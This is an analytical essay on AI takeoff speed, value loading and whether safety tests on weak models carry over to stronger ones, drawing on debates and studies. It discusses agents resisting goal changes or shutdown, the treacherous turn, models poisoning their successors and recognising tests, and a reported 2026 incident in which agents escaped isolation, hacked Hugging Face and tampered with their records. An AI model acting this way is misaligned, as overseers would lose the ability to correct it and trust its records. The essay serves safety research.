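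The figure of 76 per cent depends on averaged estimates in which doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by about 2.6. That is odd, because people who work in parallel usually duplicate some of each other's work, and in the standard model, as Ord describes it, the rate can at most double. With that cap, and r unchanged at about 1.4, each doubling would take about 82 per cent as long as the last, and the tenfold speedup would take about 23 months.

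The uncertainty in r matters more. In two of the three areas, the 90 per cent interval for r extends well below 1, where progress would slow down. The estimates come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which treats the evidence for accelerating returns as suggestive but very uncertain, because the data are weak and the models may have the wrong form. For example, the historical figures for the number of researchers are counts of people who published papers in a field.

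Computing power for experiments could limit self-improvement however capable the AI researchers are. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that software improvements alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not remove this limit by themselves, because they make the largest runs more efficient too. Researchers could get around it by learning from small experiments. OpenAI, for instance, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. However, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of algorithms that help more at larger scales. Researchers with a fixed amount of hardware might be unable to find more of these.

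Large training runs can also take three months or more, and any improvement cycle that needs one must last at least as long as the run. Developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten runs. In Forethought's example, a 30-fold gain cuts the run to a third of its length and leaves a 10-fold gain for training a stronger model. Developers could also improve a model after its main training run, without starting again.

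Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, showed how much depends on the generation time, his term for the length of one cycle of self-improvement. Progress can become infinite at a fixed date, as in Solomonoff's example, only if generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite period. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that they can shrink towards zero. If the first cycle takes 12 months and each later cycle takes half as long as the one before (q = 0.5), ten cycles take about 24 months, or 42 if no cycle can take less than three months.

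A minimum cycle length does little to help safety work that people need early, because the first three cycles still take 21 months. It also doesn't limit how much each successor improves on the last. If an explosion happened, Ord finds it plausible that progress would speed up while AI shortened the cycles, then settle into fast but steady exponential growth, and finally level off.

### The case against a fast takeoff

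Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about takeoff for several weeks in late 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that one project might go from obscurity to overwhelming power in days or weeks. Hanson replied that nothing of the kind had happened before. Farming and industry had each greatly increased the growth rate of the world economy, but the gains had spread through trade and imitation, and no single group had kept them. He also thought that intelligence depends mostly on a huge stock of knowledge and skills, which many people have to build up and can share, more than on a few deep insights that one team could find first.

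One of Hanson's examples was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory in the 1960s built computer tools to help its staff build better tools. The group invented the mouse and much else, but did not outpace the rest of the world. Yudkowsky answered that this loop was not recursive enough, because the tools never improved the brains of the people who used them. He also argued that a smooth takeoff was unlikely, because most rates of diminishing returns would make the process either die out or explode, and only a narrow range would give steady growth.

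That last argument now looks weaker. It holds in the simple models, where steady growth requires r to be exactly 1. But in models with a minimum generation time, Ord finds a wide range of outcomes in which growth speeds up without heading for infinity. Forethought adds that people might keep the pace roughly steady by putting up barriers when progress frightens them and removing them when it seems slow, much as governments did with Covid lockdowns.

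J. Storrs Hall argued in *Engineering Utopia* (2008) that an AI about as able as a person would gain little by redesigning its own chips and software. He thought it would do better to specialise in what it did well and buy the rest from other specialists. The self-improvement loop would then run through the whole economy rather than inside one machine.

Events since then have partly supported both sides. Language models needed an enormous amount of human writing, and several companies built comparable models within months of one another, much as Hanson would have expected. But a single general method produced a very wide range of abilities, which fits Yudkowsky's view better. Hanson also expected fast change, and thought that an economy run by machine intelligence might double every few weeks or months. But he rejected the idea that one project would decide everything, which removed much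 of the reason to perfect a single AI's goals before anyone switched it on.

Ord gave the most recent version of the sceptical case in July 2026, in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Where AGI timelines go wrong*. Asked whether recursive self-improvement would lead to an intelligence explosion, he answered "No", then explained that he thought it unlikely but credible. He argued that research involves much more than programming, including choosing which problems matter and inventing new designs, and he saw little evidence that AI could do this. Even instantaneous programming, he said, might not change the timelines very much. He added that even if AI could replace researchers completely, its progress might flatten out as it approached some limit, without ever speeding up first.

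Some of this evidence has changed since July. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude rose from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent in August. METR also measured faster progress at Anthropic, and if AI caused most of it, that counts against the idea that faster programming changes little. But METR had not yet seen AI contribute much of its own to the most important parts of training, so Ord's main doubt, about the hardest parts of research, remains open.

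In Yudkowsky's original scenario, a program could rewrite itself into a superintelligence within a day, so its goals would have to be right before anyone started it. Today, people can examine each model before they train the next. Ord compares the difference to planting an unfamiliar tree. A gardener who can look at the leaves every day has a much better chance of keeping it alive than one who must build a watering machine, turn it on and leave.

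### Why a capable agent would protect its goals

Regular checks help only if people can act on what they find. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the standard reason for doubting that they can. An agent that chooses actions for their expected results will judge a change to its goals in the same way, using the goals it has now. In one example, he imagines an arsonist altering a book-loving agent so that it enjoys burning books. The altered agent would be content, but the original agent would try to prevent the change because it would expect fewer books as a result.

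An agent can have a reason to avoid changes to its goal even if it has no fear of death or attachment to self. Suppose that an agent expects to save 1,000 books if it keeps its goal and 10 if its developers retrain it to collect stamps. Judged by its current goal, retraining would mean 990 fewer books saved, and the stamps would have no value. The same reasoning weighs against almost any change to almost any goal, harmful or not.

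In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described preserving one's goals as an instrumental aim, meaning one that helps an agent achieve nearly any final goal. He thought it was in some ways more basic than survival. An agent might accept being switched off if a copy with the same goals took over, but it would gain nothing by surviving with different goals.

Both writers allowed exceptions. An agent might have goals about what its own goals should be. It might also gain from visibly changing its goals, for instance by becoming truly vengeful so that nobody dares to attack it, or more trustworthy so that others will deal with it. These exceptions do not obviously help developers, because the agent would still choose the change for its own reasons.

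The premise has more serious limits. It applies to an agent that cares about future results, understands that retraining would change its goals, and is able to interfere. A system that lacks any of these has no reason to resist, or no means. Omohundro and Bostrom derived the tendency from an idealised agent with consistent goals, whereas training may produce a muddle of habits that vary with the situation. Whether a given model comes close enough to the ideal is a question for experiments. If developers could make an agent corrigible, it would accept correction even at the expense of its other goals. This does not follow from ordinary goal-seeking, so someone has to build it in, and preferably before the agent can object. (Bostrom also pointed out a dilemma here, since a system weak enough to correct safely may be too weak to hold the right goals.)

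A model that protects its goals faces its own alignment problem when it builds a stronger successor. Like its developers, it cannot read the successor's goals from the weights, so it risks creating something that works against it. It might refuse to help, or help only after solving this problem, which would slow recursive self-improvement. But if the model expected people to replace it anyway, it might try to influence the replacement, because doing nothing would not protect its goals.

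### How successors could inherit flaws

In the interview for 80,000 Hours, Ord described a line of models in which GPT-7 builds GPT-8, which builds GPT-9. If one of them were misaligned and able to scheme, it would have an incentive to give its successors its own objectives. A single failure could then corrupt every later model. Chan and colleagues likewise warn that a misaligned system could "poison" the development of successors. They note that recent generations of AI have become harder to oversee, and that as people do less of the research, they lose the opportunity and the expertise to find problems.

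A flaw can also pass from one model to the next without scheming. Models write practice problems for their successors and grade the answers. If a grader overrates confident answers, for example, the next model learns to be overconfident and may grade its own successor in the same way.

A new neural network is less certain to inherit its predecessor's goals than the self-editing program imagined in 2001, which would have copied its goals exactly unless it decided to change them. Today a new network learns its goals from data and feedback, and developers can get these from sources other than the previous model or have a different model check them. Some flaws will therefore disappear between generations and new ones may arise, but how these errors add up over many generations is a separate question.

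To influence its successor deliberately, a model would have to act against its developers without being stopped. An incident in 2026 shows that present systems can do part of this. Chan and colleagues recount that OpenAI had set about 1,200 AI agents to work on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly isolated from the rest. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. The agents were not training a successor, but developers would rely on the same safeguards, containment and accurate records, to catch a model that tried to influence one.

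### What remains if takeoff is slow

If takeoff lasts many years, people can do much of the safety work after it starts, and can use AI to speed some of it up. The premise about computing power and skill would still be true, but it would matter much less, because safety work would no longer have to be finished by the time takeoff becomes possible.

A takeoff that economists would call slow may still be fast in calendar time. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7, so each doubling takes longer than the last. If the first takes a month, software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. That is perhaps similar to how much the best AI improves each year today from all causes, but it would happen when AI could already do all of the research. People would have less than a year to deal with five doublings, even though progress was slowing down.

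The summary *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) also describes dangers that Ord sees in a temporary speedup, even if q is not below 1 for long and no explosion follows. AI may speed up work on capabilities more than work on alignment and regulation, leaving people less prepared for each level of ability than they would otherwise have been. If five years of progress happen in one, society may also skip the weaker systems whose accidents would have taught it what to regulate. And a company that was one year ahead could end up several years ahead, which gives every company a reason to race.

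The premises about goals and inheritance do not depend on speed. An agent that would resist correction after a three-month takeoff would also resist it after a ten-year one. A slow takeoff gives people more time to study each model and more chances to catch a flaw before the agent can protect it, but it does not make the flaw easier to remove after that. The deadline for this part of the work is therefore a level of ability rather than a date. Developers need to be able to find and correct a model's bad goals before it can hide them and influence the training of its successor.

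## Can lasting goals be given to a system that is still weak?

Goals are easiest to correct while a model is weak, but a weak model may be unable to hold the goals that its developers want to give it. Value loading means getting an AI to act on intended values rather than merely know of them. How early developers can do this depends on when an AI first understands those values and how long after that people can still change it.

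### Bostrom's dilemma

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that value loading could fail by coming too early or too late. An unintelligent system might be unable to understand or even represent "any humanly meaningful value", and a superintelligent one might be able to stop people from interfering with its motives. *Superintelligence 20*, the researcher Katja Grace's notes for an online reading group on the book, says that Bostrom regarded limits on what an AI can do as a short-term measure and thought people would at some point have to choose its goals.

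The obstacle to giving a weak system goals was programming them. In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), the philosopher Steve Petersen quotes Bostrom's point that computer languages have no basic term for happiness. A programmer who wanted an AI to promote happiness would have to define the word, then define the words in the definition, and so on down to mathematical operations and memory addresses. Philosophers do not even agree on how to define happiness in other abstract words.

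Petersen argued that much humbler goals have the same problem. If a company tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible, it is unclear whether staples count, or paperclips that are 20 nanometres long or exist only in a simulated world. It is also unclear whether a paperclip counts if nobody is left to clip paper with it. This last question matters most, because an AI that must make useful paperclips is much less of a threat to the people who might use them. Showing the AI a sample and asking for more things like it doesn't help, since someone still has to specify what "like" means. Petersen concluded that nobody can write in a complex goal ahead of time, so the AI has to learn it. He thought a programmer might be able to write in a very simple goal, such as making objects of an exact alloy, shape and size, but that a superintelligence with that goal would be very dangerous.

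### The window

Under Bostrom's dilemma, developers can still succeed if an AI can represent the intended values before it can prevent people from installing them. Suppose that, on an invented scale of ability, it can represent them at 40 and resist at 70. Developers then have six months if ability rises by 5 points a month, but only one month if it rises by 30. If the AI cannot represent the values until it reaches 80, it can already resist by then, so developers have no time however slowly its ability rises.

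Several things would widen the window between when an AI can understand the goals its developers want to give it and when it can resist them. The AI might learn human concepts early, or its developers might ask for something simpler than the whole of human values, such as willingness to accept correction. With good security, the AI would have to be more capable to resist successfully. It might also have no strong reason to resist. Bostrom noted that people, similarly, do not try to switch off the process by which they acquire new values.

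A fast takeoff would shorten the time between an AI understanding what people value and being able to outmanoeuvre them. Overlap between the two skills would shorten it too. An AI that understands what people value can also predict what will alarm or reassure them, so the two skills may develop close together.

### Replacing the goal, learning it, or waiting

One of Bostrom's suggestions was motivational scaffolding, in which developers give the AI a simple temporary goal, let it learn about the world, and swap in the intended goal once it has the concepts to represent it. But an AI with a goal has a reason to protect it, even if its developers meant the goal to be temporary. They would have to make the swap after the AI had learned those concepts but before it could resist, and find the right concept within the system to attach the new goal to. A temporary goal that included accepting its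 own replacement would help, but developers would then have to instill that willingness while the system was still weak.

Another approach is to give the AI a goal that refers to what people mean and let it learn the details, which avoids the hopeless task of listing every exception. *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (2026) repeats an example that Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores used in 1987 to show how much ordinary speech leaves out. Someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told yes, because there is water in the cells of the eggplant.

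In the version Bostrom favoured, the AI considers many candidate goals at once. It scores each possible outcome under every candidate and weights the scores by the probability that the candidate is the right one. Suppose there are two candidates and two plans. The bold plan scores 10 under the more likely candidate and −100 under the other, while the modest plan scores 6 under both. If the AI is 90 per cent sure of the more likely candidate, the bold plan is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so it chooses the modest one. At 99 per cent, the bold plan is worth 8.9, so the AI chooses that instead. Such an AI is cautious while it is unsure what people want, and it has a reason to find out.

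The outcome then depends on the rule that sets the probabilities. If the rule treats people's approval as evidence, for instance, the AI might reach 99 per cent by talking them into approving. Petersen objected that the method mostly replaces the original problem with that of specifying such a rule, which nobody knew how to do. Bostrom himself called the method "wildly computationally intractable".

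Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky also works, considered the shortcut of telling a seed AI to drop its first goals and become friendly once it is clever enough to know what that means. He objected that someone has to write that instruction in code, and the young program doesn't yet understand the words. His answer appears in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a 2023 LessWrong post by Matthew Barnett.

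Petersen raised a more basic doubt about learning goals, which he called Hume's dilemma. If an AI changes its final goal for a reason, the standard behind that reason seems to have been its real goal all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the AI has learned nothing. Yet people do seem to learn better goals, as Scrooge did. Petersen answered that an agent can fill in a vague goal by making all its aims and beliefs fit together. He thought a superintelligence reasoning this way might come to take account of its designers' aims and eventually everyone's. But a coherent agent might also be cruel, and Petersen put the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at only about 30 per cent.

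An AI resists new motives only if it is already running with different ones, so Grace asked why not wait to switch it on until it is smart enough to understand human values. She read Bostrom as saying that even an AI whose basic intelligence was complete would have to be switched on and interact with the world for a time to acquire the concepts.

Today's developers do something close to what Grace described. A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, where it learns to predict a huge body of text. Developers then train it to act as an assistant or agent, which is called post-training. When post-training begins, the model already has a good grasp of words like "honest" and "harmful", though it has not pursued any project in the world. However, the two stages don't fully separate knowledge from motives, because a model can pick up habits as well as facts from the text.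 Post-training also builds new abilities, so the system keeps getting more capable while it acquires its motives.

### Do language models dissolve the dilemma?

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose criticism of Bostrom appears in Grace's notes, expected understanding ethics to be one of AI's easier problems. He pointed out that a master manipulator would need to know what people consider moral. He proposed giving a superintelligence a list of admirable dead people and telling it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. If an AI could understand human morality, he found it hard to see why getting it to follow that morality would be technically difficult.

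The first part of this has proved true of language models. In 2023, GPT-4 could answer ethical questions sensibly while it was still far weaker than human experts at research. Since then, people have argued about how much this helps.

Barnett distinguished three achievements that people often conflate. An AI might understand human values internally. People might have a tool that can judge any outcome they ask about, about as well as an ordinary person would. Or the AI might care about human values. Barnett agreed that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values and always thought it hard to make one care about them. But he argued that MIRI had also expected the tool to be hard to build, and that GPT-4 came close to providing it.

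Barnett's evidence included a 2017 talk by MIRI's Nate Soares about the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go, and said the instructions left out many things Mickey cared about. GPT-4 generally followed the intention behind an instruction, so Barnett thought MIRI should conclude that alignment was easier than it had believed.

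Yudkowsky replied that he had not thought at any time since 1996 that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. He said the hard part was shaping what it prefers, and that the complexity of human values matters because it makes the right preferences harder to instill. He later added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, his 2007 parable about a wish that goes wrong, saying the parable was about what an AI must be made to want. Barnett objected that he had never accused MIRI of expecting AI to misunderstand people.

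Much of the thread was about who had said what, but some of it was about how useful the tool would be. One sceptic said that a very short program could also phone a stranger and ask what is good, and nobody thinks this solves alignment. Others answered that a stranger is slow and doesn't know the situation, whereas a language model could be part of the AI's own thinking. Another sceptic thought that developers should give the AI values such as corrigibility, and that these were missing from the training data because people don't have them. The reply was that people write about these values, so a model can learn the concepts.

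Barnett's argument about timing is the stronger one. He guessed that MIRI had expected AI to understand language only just before it reached general human-level ability, too late for anyone to use that understanding in alignment. He quoted a colleague of Yudkowsky's who conceded that the two of them had not expected such language ability so early. A year after *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett restated his claim more carefully, saying that language models usually do what the user meant, whereas older thought experiments had imagined an AI that pursued a flawed goal to its literal extreme.

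The dispute revived in 2025 over a passage in *Superintelligence* in which an AI with the goal of making people happy plants electrodes in their brains. Bostrom wrote that the AI might well understand that its programmers meant something else, but would care only about the goal in its code. Some readers took this to show that he had already allowed for everything that language models can do. The other side answered that in Bostrom's story the understanding comes too late to use, because the programmers have to write the goal before the AI exists and can no longer change it by the time the AI knows what they meant. Now a good representation of happiness is available at the start of training.

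Even that side's position did not require believing that alignment would happen by itself. The proponent of this reading expected bad results from simply rewarding an AI according to a language model's judgement, and said only that a problem that had seemed impossible was now a tricky one. A critic replied that nobody can extract the exact concept of human values from a network and make it another system's goal. The model's concept might also be good enough for conversation but not for a powerful system to pursue as far as it can.

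This weakens the dilemma but doesn't resolve it. Its claim about weak systems was wrong, or at least applied only to systems much weaker than GPT-4, so the window opens earlier than Bostrom feared. Early understanding may also help with motives, since *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that human concepts are more likely to shape an AI's motives if they are present from an early stage. Natural selection couldn't attach our ancestors' desires to genetic fitness because they had no concept of it.

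### Knowing a value and acting on it

A model can judge an action to be wrong in a story, then take the same action when the decision is its own. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) measures this gap by presenting each scenario twice. The model first judges the act as an observer, then faces a matching situation as an agent, and the researchers log what it does. This distinguishes models that fail to identify the act as wrong from those that identify it as wrong and do it anyway. The paper's main conclusion, stated in its subtitle, is that post-training decides whether models act on their own moral judgement.

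The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the gap between moral judgement and action "widens sharply" once models work as autonomous agents. In simulated companies and other stress tests, models that scored well on moral judgement sometimes acted destructively when their goals conflicted or when they were under social pressure. Researchers designed these tests to provoke failures, so the results do not show how often models fail in ordinary use, but they do count against Davis's view that a system that understands morality can easily follow it. Psychologists have studied the same gap in people for decades without concluding that people have no values. The question for value loading is how reliably a system acts on its values when other goals or pressures conflict with them.

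### Do trained models resist new values?

Experiments can also test the other half of Bostrom's dilemma, that an AI may resist attempts to change its values. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, fine-tuned three pretrained models (gave them further training on a small dataset) and saved a copy after each third of the data. They then trained earlier copies to imitate later ones, and later copies to imitate earlier ones. Going back was easier, with a lower training error in all 27 comparisons. In one, the error was 0.159 going back and 0.202 going forward.

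With the safety dataset, the difference was less than 6 per cent for both of the older Llama 2 models. The two directions also involve imitating different answers, so part of the difference may arise only because the earlier copies' answers are easier to predict.

In a second, more informative experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, such as safe answers to dangerous questions, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more good examples started out better, but they deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The decline levelled off after an initial drop, which was steeper in larger models, at least between 0.5 and 7 billion weights, and in models with more pretraining.

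Ji and colleagues compared this to pulling on two springs joined end to end, where the stiffer spring stretches less. In their theory, the amount of training data corresponds to stiffness. If a model had 1,000 times as much pretraining data as safety data, further training would disturb its safety behaviour about 1,000 times as much as it would disturb what the model learned in pretraining. The proof depends on an assumption about how the data are distributed, and the experiments did not check the exact ratio.

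The "resistance" in the title is therefore a statistical pull back towards pretraining, which doesn't require the model to be aware of the change or object to it. This is nearly the reverse of what Bostrom feared, because these models lost their most recent values too easily. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) found something similar in two small open models. Training them on subtly harmful medical advice made them less aligned on questions about self-interest, and the effect grew with the share of harmful data. Most of this change disappeared from the test results when the models reasoned before answering, so a developer could easily miss it.

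If later training pulls a model back towards its pretraining, developers could instil values during pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried this with four models of 6.9 billion weights, which differed only in their training text about AI. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, the researchers added invented documents, making up about 1 per cent of the training data, in which AIs behaved well for one model and badly for the other. They then asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own.

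| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices before post-training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% |

The invented documents covered the same scenarios as these questions, which makes the drop to 9 per cent less surprising. But the rate also fell, from 40 to 6 per cent, on questions that the documents did not cover.

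All four models then went through the same post-training, with about 2 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Afterwards, with a prompt that asked for good behaviour, the model trained on the good documents still made misaligned choices 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the ordinary model. The harm from the bad documents did not last, and the model trained on them ended up better than the ordinary one. Adding the good documents only in the last tenth of the earlier training gave most of the benefit. These results come from small models answering multiple-choice questions, so they measure judgement more than conduct, but they suggest that developers can begin value loading before there is an agent that could object.

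Within post-training, too, the early stages matter most. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked four models 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, at intervals during post-training. Another model classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Most of the change in the answers came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. One small model became 38 percentage points more likely to be neutral on immigration, and nearly all of that increase happened in the first 9 per cent of supervised fine-tuning.

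The next stage, preference training, uses pairs of better and worse answers. On three of the topics, it typically moved a model's stance by about 10 points, and by 27 at most. The shifts were small because the two answers in a standard pair usually express nearly the same values, so there is little for the model to learn. When Bhatia and colleagues wrote pairs with clearly different values, preference training could change the model's stance.

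Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested whether developers can remove a value that a model has already learned. Using 200 American survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently, they trained eleven versions of one model on anything from 0 to 100 per cent Democratic answers. They then retrained each version on a new mixture. A second round of supervised fine-tuning made every version even-handed when the new mixture was roughly balanced. With preference training, a balanced mixture left the models close to where they had started, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of answers from the other side to become even-handed. With some methods that included reinforcement learning, no mixture could make certain models even-handed.

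The last result probably has a simple mechanical cause. If a model almost always gives the same answer, reinforcement learning has few other answers to reward. A model can therefore be hard to retrain even if it does nothing to protect its values, and changing the training method may be enough to solve the problem.

The replacement preferences were also fragile, which is a problem for motivational scaffolding. Liu and colleagues trained some models to be Republican and then Democratic, and compared them with models that had been Democratic throughout. When they trained both groups towards Republican answers, 37 per cent of the reversed models' Democratic answers flipped, against 26 per cent for the consistent ones. With an extra stage of training beforehand, the figures were 83 and 28 per cent. Yet when the researchers only told the models to ignore earlier instructions and give the Republican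 answer, the reversed models changed no more than 6 per cent of their answers. A replacement value can therefore seem firm in conversation but give way easily under further training. Opinions on survey questions are very different from the goals of a capable agent, but a developer who replaces a goal would want to check for the same weakness.

None of these results required a model to have a view about being changed. *Utility Engineering* (2025) looked for such views in models' stated preferences and found that larger models were less willing to accept large changes to their future values, but cautioned that this did not show active resistance. Other experiments, including work by Greenblatt and colleagues in 2024, have found models acting to protect their existing goals during training. Developers still control the data, the training method and the saved copies, so a model that resists today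 can make retraining harder but cannot prevent it. Developers can therefore still change a model's goals, but their control weakens as they hand more of the training to AI.

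## Do safety tests on a weak system predict how a stronger one behaves?

Developers have the most control over a model's goals while it is weak, so that is a good time to test whether their methods work. But a good result is useful only if it also holds for the model's successors, and there are several reasons it might not.

### Why a method might stop working

A weak system may pass a safety test only because it is unable to do the dangerous thing. A model that cannot write a working cyberattack will pass any test of whether it would launch one, whatever its motives. Its developers also get no practice at correcting the behaviour, because it never occurs.

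Many methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, also rely on people being able to judge what the AI produces. Suppose that raters pick the better of two answers 95 per cent of the time in school mathematics but only half the time in research mathematics. Their ratings of research answers are then no better than chance, and if some wrong answers are persuasive, training will favour those. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) cites experiments in which weak supervisors drew out only part of a strong model's ability. In other experiments, oversight succeeded less often as the gap in ability between overseer and model grew.

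Good detection tools can offset this. Canale also cites a study of Llama 3 models in which researchers used a lie detector that caught 99 per cent of lies. The share of deception that went undetected fell from 34 per cent for a model with 1 billion weights to 14 per cent for one with 405 billion. The trend was reliable only if the detector caught at least 80 per cent of lies.

Finally, a system with bad goals may behave well because it is weak. Even if it is able to misbehave and people are able to recognise misbehaviour, it has a reason to wait until it is stronger.

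### The treacherous turn

Bostrom called this last possibility the treacherous turn. While an AI with bad goals is weak, it cooperates, because people would otherwise switch it off or retrain it. Once it is strong enough to win, it rebels without warning. Suppose such an AI values a successful takeover at 100, being left to run at 10 and being shut down at 0. If a rebellion has a probability p of success, the AI expects 100p from rebelling and 10 from cooperating, so it behaves just like an AI with good goals until p exceeds 10 per cent.

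Bostrom thought the deception could take many forms. An AI might hide some of its abilities, or even encourage its engineers to shut it down if it expected them to build a replacement with similar goals. He also described a turn without early deceit, in which an AI pleases its sponsor by ordinary means until it becomes clever enough to think of a harmful shortcut.

The obvious safeguard is to test an AI many times in a controlled environment and release it only if it behaves well. Bostrom's objection is that people cannot infer that an AI is safe from the fact that it seems safe. *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (Danaher, 2015) compares this objection to sceptical theism. Many philosophers count suffering that seems to serve no purpose as evidence against a good and all-powerful God. Sceptical theists answer that God may have reasons beyond human understanding,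 so people cannot infer that the suffering is pointless. Danaher, who was sympathetic to work on AI risk, thought the comparison might either reduce Bostrom's position to absurdity or give people a further reason to share his fears.

Test results can change the probability that a model is hostile without settling the question. Suppose developers start with a 20 per cent chance that a model is secretly hostile. A safe model passes every test, and a hostile one fails 1 test in 10. After 100 passes, the chance that the model is hostile is about 1 in 150,000. If a hostile model fails 1 test in 100, the same record leaves a chance of about 8 per cent. If it never fails, the chance stays at 20 per cent. These figures assume that each test is an independent chance to fail, which is wrong if the model can reliably recognise tests.

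LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn* quotes Goertzel's 2016 argument that an AI with limited resources would find it much easier to learn human values than to fake them, because a web of lies soon becomes complicated. On this view, known as the "sordid stumble", an early AI with bad values would slip up often and give itself away before it became a competent liar. That is plausible for clumsy early systems, but developers would still have to find the cause of the bad behavior, because retraining the model until it passed the tests might make it better at lying.

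Researchers disagree about whether larger models are better at telling a test from real use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that this ability grows smoothly with size. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) found no such pattern. It used a simple classifier, trained to detect from a model's internal activity whether a prompt was a test. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier's best score for the Gemma 2 models fell from 0.76 at 2 billion weights to 0.59 at 27 billion. For Qwen 2.5, the score rose, fell and then partly recovered as model size increased. A high score shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the model uses it.

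Some of the most capable models remark that they may be in a test. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 did this significantly more than earlier models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model voiced this suspicion so often. A model that recognised tests without mentioning it would be harder to deal with, because evaluators might not know there was a problem.

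### Could capabilities outrun alignment?

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares made a broader claim that does not depend on an AI hiding its goals from the start. He expected that some AI would eventually master fields far outside its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and that its alignment would not carry over to them. He called this a "sharp left turn". In his view, recursive self-improvement could cause it but was not required, since humans outstripped other animals without redesigning their own brains.

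His main analogy was evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who spread their genes, but it did so by giving them appetites such as hunger and sexual desire. When people became intelligent enough to understand genetic fitness, they kept these appetites rather than adopting fitness as their goal, and they invented condoms so they could have sex without reproducing.

Soares thought abilities would carry over because many different tasks teach the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking. An AI that learns to avoid wishful thinking in one field can avoid it in the next. But good thinking can serve almost any goal, so nothing similar leads an AI to the goals its developers prefer. Good thinking may also undermine their safeguards. If developers have trained an AI to accept shutdown, and it later works out that staying on would help with nearly everything it wants, its reasoning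 will work against its training.

In Soares's illustration, a fictional company called OpenMind trains AIs in games and simulations to follow instructions, allow themselves to be removed from the game and answer moral questions. The training goes well, and the staff conclude that alignment is easy. Then one system's abilities increase sharply and the safeguards fail. Soares therefore expected scores on alignment tests to improve before such a leap and to give developers a false sense of security.

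He conceded that sceptics would probably see little to change their minds until it was too late. He could imagine changing his own mind if AI passed certain levels of ability without a turn, but he did not say which levels. Claude has taken on a growing role in Anthropic's research without an obvious turn, which counts somewhat against him, though it would count for more if he had named a level in advance.

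The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky's similar arguments in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that an AI learns an accurate picture of the world more robustly than it learns to be nice. But he considered natural selection a weak analogy for AI training, because people can shape training deliberately, and he preferred the analogy of animal breeding. He thought that if humans were bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, they would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behaviour, though the breeding might break down at a level far beyond present human abilities.

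*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review by Steven Byrnes, also presents the opposite claim, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. It attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people supervise the AI. An AI learning on its own finds out from experience when its beliefs are wrong, but experience does not correct its goals in the same way. People who supervise it closely can correct both. Byrnes ended up mostly pessimistic. His distinction is a reason to worry about recursive self-improvement in particular, since people supervise AI less closely as it takes over more of the research.

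### Can people rehearse the attempt that matters?

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". He and Soares developed the point in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that people can survive their mistakes while an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist changes to its goals. Once it is strong enough to succeed in killing everyone, it must never try. Developers therefore have to finish all their testing before the AI reaches that point and rely on those results afterward.

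Yudkowsky and Soares compared safety tests on a weak AI to making a colleague, Bob, the mock dictator of a town to see whether he could be trusted with a country. The townspeople are watching Bob and can still beat him up and refuse him the job. If he commanded a real army, he would have different options. Developers could try to convince an AI that it has a real chance to take over, but then they would be testing an AI that is weak enough to fool. To apply the results to a stronger AI, they would need a theory of how minds change as they become more capable, and they could not test that theory in advance. If the AI builds its own successors, those may also work differently inside from anything people have studied.

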